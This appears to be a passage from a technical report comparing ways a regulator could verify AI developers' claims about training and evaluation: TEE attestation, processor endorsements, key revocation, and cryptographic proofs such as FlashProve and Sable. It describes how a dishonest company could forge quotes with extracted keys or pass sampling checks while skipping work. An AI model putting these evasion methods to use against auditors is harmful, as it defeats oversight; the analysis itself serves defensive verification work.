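DCEA adds the cloud provider to the parties that a regulator has to trust. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by arguing that the provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with a customer's server. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different system from Schnabl and colleagues' similarly named one, recommends a neutral host for the same reason. A developer who hosts the machine could forge certificates, and a hostile host could steal the developer's files.

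If the company in the running example trains in its own data centre, it would issue the certificates used as evidence of its own honesty. The regulator would learn nothing from them, even though the cryptography would work. This isn't rare among large developers. Google runs a cloud and trains its own models, so a certificate from Google's cloud about one of those models comes from an interested party. Other cloud companies own stakes in the developers that rent from them.

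The company could run evaluations at a neutral host, since they need few machines for a short time, and keep training in its own data centre. The regulator could then rely on the score but would have much weaker evidence about the training data. Moving a large training run to a rival's data centre would be expensive, and the company would have to trust the rival's physical security with its weights.

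### Lists of trusted processors

Several simpler schemes skip the measurements of the host and have someone sign a statement that a particular processor belongs to a particular organisation.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Works on | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through the TPM | TDX in the prototype | Needs TPMs and measured host software |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Other organisations can't generally use it |
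| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, or someone who signs for it | SGX and TDX | Nobody can revoke a single endorsement |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations together | Machines registered by chip identifier | Witnesses have to verify each machine |

TEE Anchor has the lowest overhead. The organisation signs a certificate for each processor's permanent identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the attestation quote. This added about 5 milliseconds to each check. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines, but a company that hosts its own machines can.

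Intel's version names the owner of each machine. A regulator can treat an endorsement that names the company under investigation as a warning. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format and lets the verifier decide whose endorsements to trust.

Old endorsements are a weak point. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. If a cloud provider sold a three-year-old server to the company, the endorsement would still list the server as the cloud provider's for two more years, even while the company had it on a workbench. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands, because the reset gives it a new identity that the old endorsement doesn't match. The seller has to do the reset, because a dishonest buyer would skip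 it.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance depends less on trust in a single organisation. Its members register which processors are at which locations, and a majority must approve each addition. So far, people verify each processor's location in person. A training run on 125 machines with two processors each would need 250 such checks.

### Updates, revocation and inspections

Firmware updates can block some physical attacks. In December 2025, AMD released updates against one that let an attacker run code on its Secure Processor, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model. The memory attacks are harder to block because the encryption is built into the chip's circuits, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change it. An integrity setting on newer Xeons gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but a lasting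 fix requires a new processor design, and regulators would have to wait for companies to buy the new chips.

Revocation works quickly when somebody reports the theft. The TEE.fail researchers had published a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel added that key to its revocation list. Intel warned that the bot's sample verification tool would still accept the fakes because it came with an old copy of the list. Intel's supporting material stays valid for up to 30 days, so a careless verifier might accept a revoked key for weeks. The bigger problem is that a company that extracts a key to deceive a regulator has no reason to tell Intel.

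A company that insists on using its own data centre could accept physical controls instead. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could vouch for such machines if they have tamper-evident enclosures and keep records of intrusions. Periodic inspections alone would be weak, since an attack that takes 15 minutes could happen between two visits. Seals also protect a machine only once they are applied, so an inspector should first supervise a factory reset, after which a key extracted earlier no longer matches the machine's identity. These controls take staff time for every server, and inspectors need access whenever a technician replaces a memory module.

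Another option is to repeat the work on chips from a second maker, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest for audits. A company that forged the first result would then have to forge the second too. If it owns both machines, though, this may take only a little more effort, since researchers have extracted attestation secrets from both Intel and AMD processors. Using a second host therefore gives more protection than using a second brand of chip, because, as the Ritual engineer explains, one honest operator who gets a different result is enough to expose a false one.

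Running a computation twice is practical for evaluations, which cost little to repeat. The two scores may differ slightly, so the regulator has to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate. Repetition is less practical for training, because a second run doubles the cost and the two models would probably have different hashes.

### Old evidence after a key leaks

Suppose that in 2028 Intel revokes the key of the machine that fine-tuned the company's model in 2026. The quote from 2026 was sound evidence if nobody had the key at the time. But anyone who has the key now can produce an identical-looking quote dated 2026, and nobody can tell the two apart by their signatures.

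An independent record of the date helps. If the company published the quote in a public log in 2026, a thief who got the key in 2027 can't have written it. The regulator still has to know when the key leaked, and the revocation date gives only the latest possible time. A company that owned the machine could have extracted the key on the day the server arrived, so the log entry proves very little in that case. If a neutral cloud provider had the machine and the leak followed a known break-in or sale, quotes logged before then remain reasonably good evidence.

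This is more damaging than a bug in a training library, because a quote the regulator can't date no longer shows that anything ran. The regulator also has to review everything that depends on such quotes. If the regulator can no longer rely on the fine-tuning quote, nothing connects the licensed dataset to the model, though the evaluation quote from another machine still supports the 71%.

The company can repeat a test on an uncompromised machine, but repeating the fine-tuning would mean replacing the model. If the model took months to train, the regulator would more likely have to decide whether the remaining records are good enough.

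## Cryptographic proofs as an alternative to trusted hardware

A regulator who worries about stolen signing keys could ask the company for evidence that doesn't depend on a chip. The argument for using hardware anyway starts from four requirements for property attestation, which Asokan lists in slides on Laminator and PAL\*M:

1. **Efficiency.** Producing the evidence adds little to the cost of the operation.
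2. **Scalability.** Many verifiers can check the same evidence.
3. **Versatility.** The method supports many properties, in both training and inference.
4. **Robustness.** A dishonest prover can't get a false claim accepted.

Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that TEEs meet all four requirements and that the alternatives don't. The requirements are hard to dispute, but much of the evidence against the alternatives dates from 2024 or earlier, and proofs now require much less computation.

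### The alternatives

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. To prove that a model produced an answer, a company first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to the model's weights without disclosing them. It then writes the model's arithmetic as equations over a finite field and proves that the committed weights, the query and the answer satisfy those equations. In principle, this method works for any computation, including training.

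Several recent systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the prover claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are 0 or 1. The prover sends the partial sum over y, which is 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, then picks a random x, say 4, where the partial sum is 30. The prover then sends f(4, y) = 9 + 12y, whose values at 0 and 1 must add up to 30. After one more random choice, the verifier needs only one value of f. A prover who lies about the total has to send a wrong linear function in some round, and it agrees with the correct one at no more than one value. In a large field, the verifier's random choice will almost certainly be a different value. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of terms.

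Older proofs were prohibitively slow. Proving one training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier, took about 15 minutes, and the logistic regression proofs mentioned earlier took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training.

In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute on data that none of them can read. To share the number 48 modulo 101, for example, a company gives 90 to one server and 59 to another. Each share alone looks random. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Duddu and colleagues used two servers to check the distribution of an attribute in a dataset and train a small classifier on it. The check moved 0.01 GB between the servers, while training took 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 GB.

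Statistical methods look for traces that a computation leaves behind. In proof of learning, the company saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier repeats some of the steps between them. GPUs round differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest company could use that tolerance to construct a false training history. Asokan calls the method error-prone and cites two papers that attack it.

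Distribution inference estimates what share of the training data has some attribute. The verifier trains 1,000 models on datasets with known shares, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's first layer of weights. Duddu and colleagues set the classifier to accept 5% of false claims. On census data, it accepted all true claims about models trained on only men or only women, but just 13% of true claims about models trained on about half women. Small changes to the first layer could also make it accept false claims. Training the classifier on such altered models helped, but it still accepted up to 35% of them for some properties.

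Statistical methods can also check individual answers. *TOPLOC* fingerprints the intermediate values of a language model and detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests. However, the verifier needs the weights, which a company with a closed model won't give to its customers.

### What proofs cost in 2026

In November 2026, two projects published proofs for much larger language models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at several other institutions. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running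 the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives the time to process a prompt as the baseline for these figures. Models process a prompt faster per token than they write an answer, so the ratio should be lower for services that mostly write answers.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves an answer from Qwen2.5-32B, with 4,096 tokens including the prompt, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, a system from 2024. Another recent system, described in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), is slower and took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 model.

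For fine-tuning, the best results cover small adapters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per training step for one size of adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice as large. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports 122 seconds for a model with three billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, apparently also for a single step. At 16.8 seconds per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove on one machine.

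None of these systems proves the full training of a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proof of training", but the company proves only how well its finished model predicts test texts. The company commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so it cannot adjust the model to the test, but the proof reveals nothing about the training data. The proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations that the prototype covers.

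| Claim | Cryptographic proof | Added by hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 41 to 94 times the normal computing time | About 1 second, if the service has already hashed the model |
| Test result | 131 s at 13 billion parameters, for the covered operations | 2.6% for MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B, with the test data in memory |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 17 to 249 s per step | About 1.4% for a whole run |
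| Training a language model from scratch | No complete system among those above | About 6% for GPT-2 |

The hardware column excludes the slowdown from the TEE itself, which was about a fifth for inference on an H100. Even with that slowdown included, hardware adds far less overhead than cryptographic proofs in every row.

The regulator may still be able to afford a proof of a single important answer. A customer whose insurance claim a chatbot rejected could reasonably demand a proof that costs a few cents, although proving every answer would multiply the service's computing costs by at least 40. Proving a short fine-tuning run is also feasible, since 500 steps at 16.8 seconds each take a little over two hours.

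By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the text so far. That suits the MMLU benchmark, where each answer is a single letter. If each of the 14,042 questions takes one proof of 1,024 tokens, proving the whole test would take about 36 hours on one H100. The test normally takes minutes, but a developer of large models could spare the extra computing time.

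### Floating-point arithmetic and sampling

A proof needs one correct result for every calculation, and ordinary GPU arithmetic doesn't provide it. Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. If every sum is rounded to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The order on a GPU depends on the software and on how many requests are processed together.

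FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof applies to this version, so the company has to serve it or accept that the proof describes a different model. If the company proves a score of 71%, the regulator should treat that as the whole-number version's score. On a standard text collection, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Test scores can change much less. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU.

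FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens. Its optional policy for whole answers holds tokens to a looser standard than being the most likely one, and it accepts answers that the provider has cut short. Sable proves every token, the stopping point and the random choices, which it derives from the customer's nonce. Because Sable's arithmetic is exact, repeating a request with the same nonce gives the same answer, so the insurer can't keep retrying until it gets a rejection.

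Song keeps the original floating-point model and proves only a random sample of the work. The company commits to the intermediate values of a run, and a hash then selects pieces to check. Each piece has to be correct within a rounding tolerance. If a share s of the work is wrong, k samples all miss it with probability

(1 − s)^k

With s = 0.5 and k = 105, this probability is 2^−105, so even a company that makes 2^64 attempts will almost certainly fail. But the guarantee covers only cheating above the threshold. At the default of one half, the company could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples, and a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, already took 450 seconds of GPU time.

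*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a much faster sampling method, which opens the committed values along a path through the network. Committing to a run takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. Checking one path can miss errors elsewhere, so it provides weaker evidence than a proof of the whole run.

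Hardware attestation avoids the arithmetic problem because it identifies the program that ran instead of proving each calculation. The company can serve its ordinary model and choose tokens by whatever method the reviewed program specifies.

### Many properties and many verifiers

Asokan's objection that cryptographic methods support only properties that suit cryptography now seems too strong. In the design by Liang and colleagues, the auditor can choose a measure of accuracy, of fairness between two groups, or of how readily the model refuses harmful requests. Zero-knowledge virtual machines, which prove the execution of ordinary programs, extend the range further. The range is limited largely by the computing resources needed to prove a large computation.

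Zero-knowledge proofs also work well when there are many independent verifiers. Anyone with the commitment can check a proof without contacting the company or consulting Intel's list of revoked keys. But each FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. For the MMLU example, every verifier would have to download about 264 GB and use about 82 hours of processor time, unless work can be shared across proofs. A hardware quote for the same score is tiny and takes almost no time to check.

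Multi-party computation convinces only people who trust the servers. Proof of learning and distribution inference require access to the model, so neither suits a company that wants to convince the public without releasing its weights.

### When an assumption fails

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What can happen if that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the physical security of the machine and the reviewed program | The company signs results of computations that never happened |
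| Zero-knowledge proof | The underlying mathematics, the equations and the verifier's code | The company proves a false statement |
| Multi-party computation, as Duddu and colleagues use it | Two servers that follow the protocol and don't share data | The servers reconstruct the data or return a false result |
| Proof of learning or distribution inference | Error rates that hold up against deliberate evasion | A false claim passes as an honest one |

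A zero-knowledge proof removes the physical weakness of trusted hardware, because owning the machine doesn't help the company prove something false. The software can still be wrong. Solberg points out that if the equations don't limit the size of the numbers, the company can substitute one number for another that is equal to it in modular arithmetic, and the proof still passes. Modulo 101, for example, 105 and 4 are the same number.

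Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a bug that their AI auditing tool found in a library for OpenVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The library did not properly check a value from the prover, so a dishonest prover could make false equations of a certain kind pass as true. Only programs that used this library were vulnerable, because the proof system itself was sound. OpenVM has fixed the bug.

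Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's security properties in the proof assistant Lean. However, Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Someone still has to review this software, much as an endorser reviews a measurer.

A software bug can affect every company that uses the same proof system, whereas an extracted key belongs to one processor. But a company can recover from a bug more easily, because if it kept the weights and the query, it can use the corrected software to produce a new proof of an old answer. It can't recreate a trustworthy hardware quote for a training run that has already finished.

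A correct proof can still leak information about the model's weights. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment covers only about 16 million requests. The company then has to make a new one, which takes about 39 minutes.

### Combining the methods

Duddu and colleagues combine distribution inference, a statistical test, with multi-party computation, which gives an exact check. Every company first takes the statistical test, which needs less computation, and a company that fails can appeal and pay for the exact check. This saves a lot of computation when the statistical test works well. But for the census data with about half women, 87% of honest companies would fail the first test and have to appeal. In the other version, the verifier sets the test to reject few honest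 companies and rechecks a random sample of those that pass.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to check the answers from a service that already uses multi-party computation to protect its customers' queries. On Llama-2-7B, the method is about 15 times as fast as the zero-knowledge method it was compared with, but its guarantees are weaker.

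Laminator's verifier already combines hardware attestations with external certificates by matching their hashes. Asokan calls the collection an "assertion bundle" and allows it to draw on various sources. The bundle could therefore include a zero-knowledge proof if the verifier can check it and connect it to the other evidence.

That connection takes some work because FlashProve and Sable commit to a whole-number version of the model, not to the file the company trained. A trust domain could convert the model with a reviewed program and attest both the original model's hash and the new commitment. The conversion is a form of quantisation, which PAL\*M already covers. If the model is public, anyone could repeat Sable's conversion and check the result without special hardware.

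The regulator could then use hardware evidence for most answers and proofs for a sample. The company would sign each answer with an attested key and publish a hash of the day's answers. After the hash is published, the regulator would choose some answers at random for the company to prove. If proving takes 50 times as much computation as answering, proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 5% to the total computation. If 1% of the answers are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. A company with a stolen attestation key could sign false answers, but it couldn't prove them.

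This works only if the company serves the whole-number model and keeps the queries. The company also has to publish the hash before it learns which answers the regulator will choose. Otherwise, it could behave honestly on only those answers.

If the regulator doubted the hardware quote, the company could use the same approach to prove the 71% test score. The link to the licensed dataset would still depend on the hardware, unless the fine-tuning run was short enough to prove step by step.
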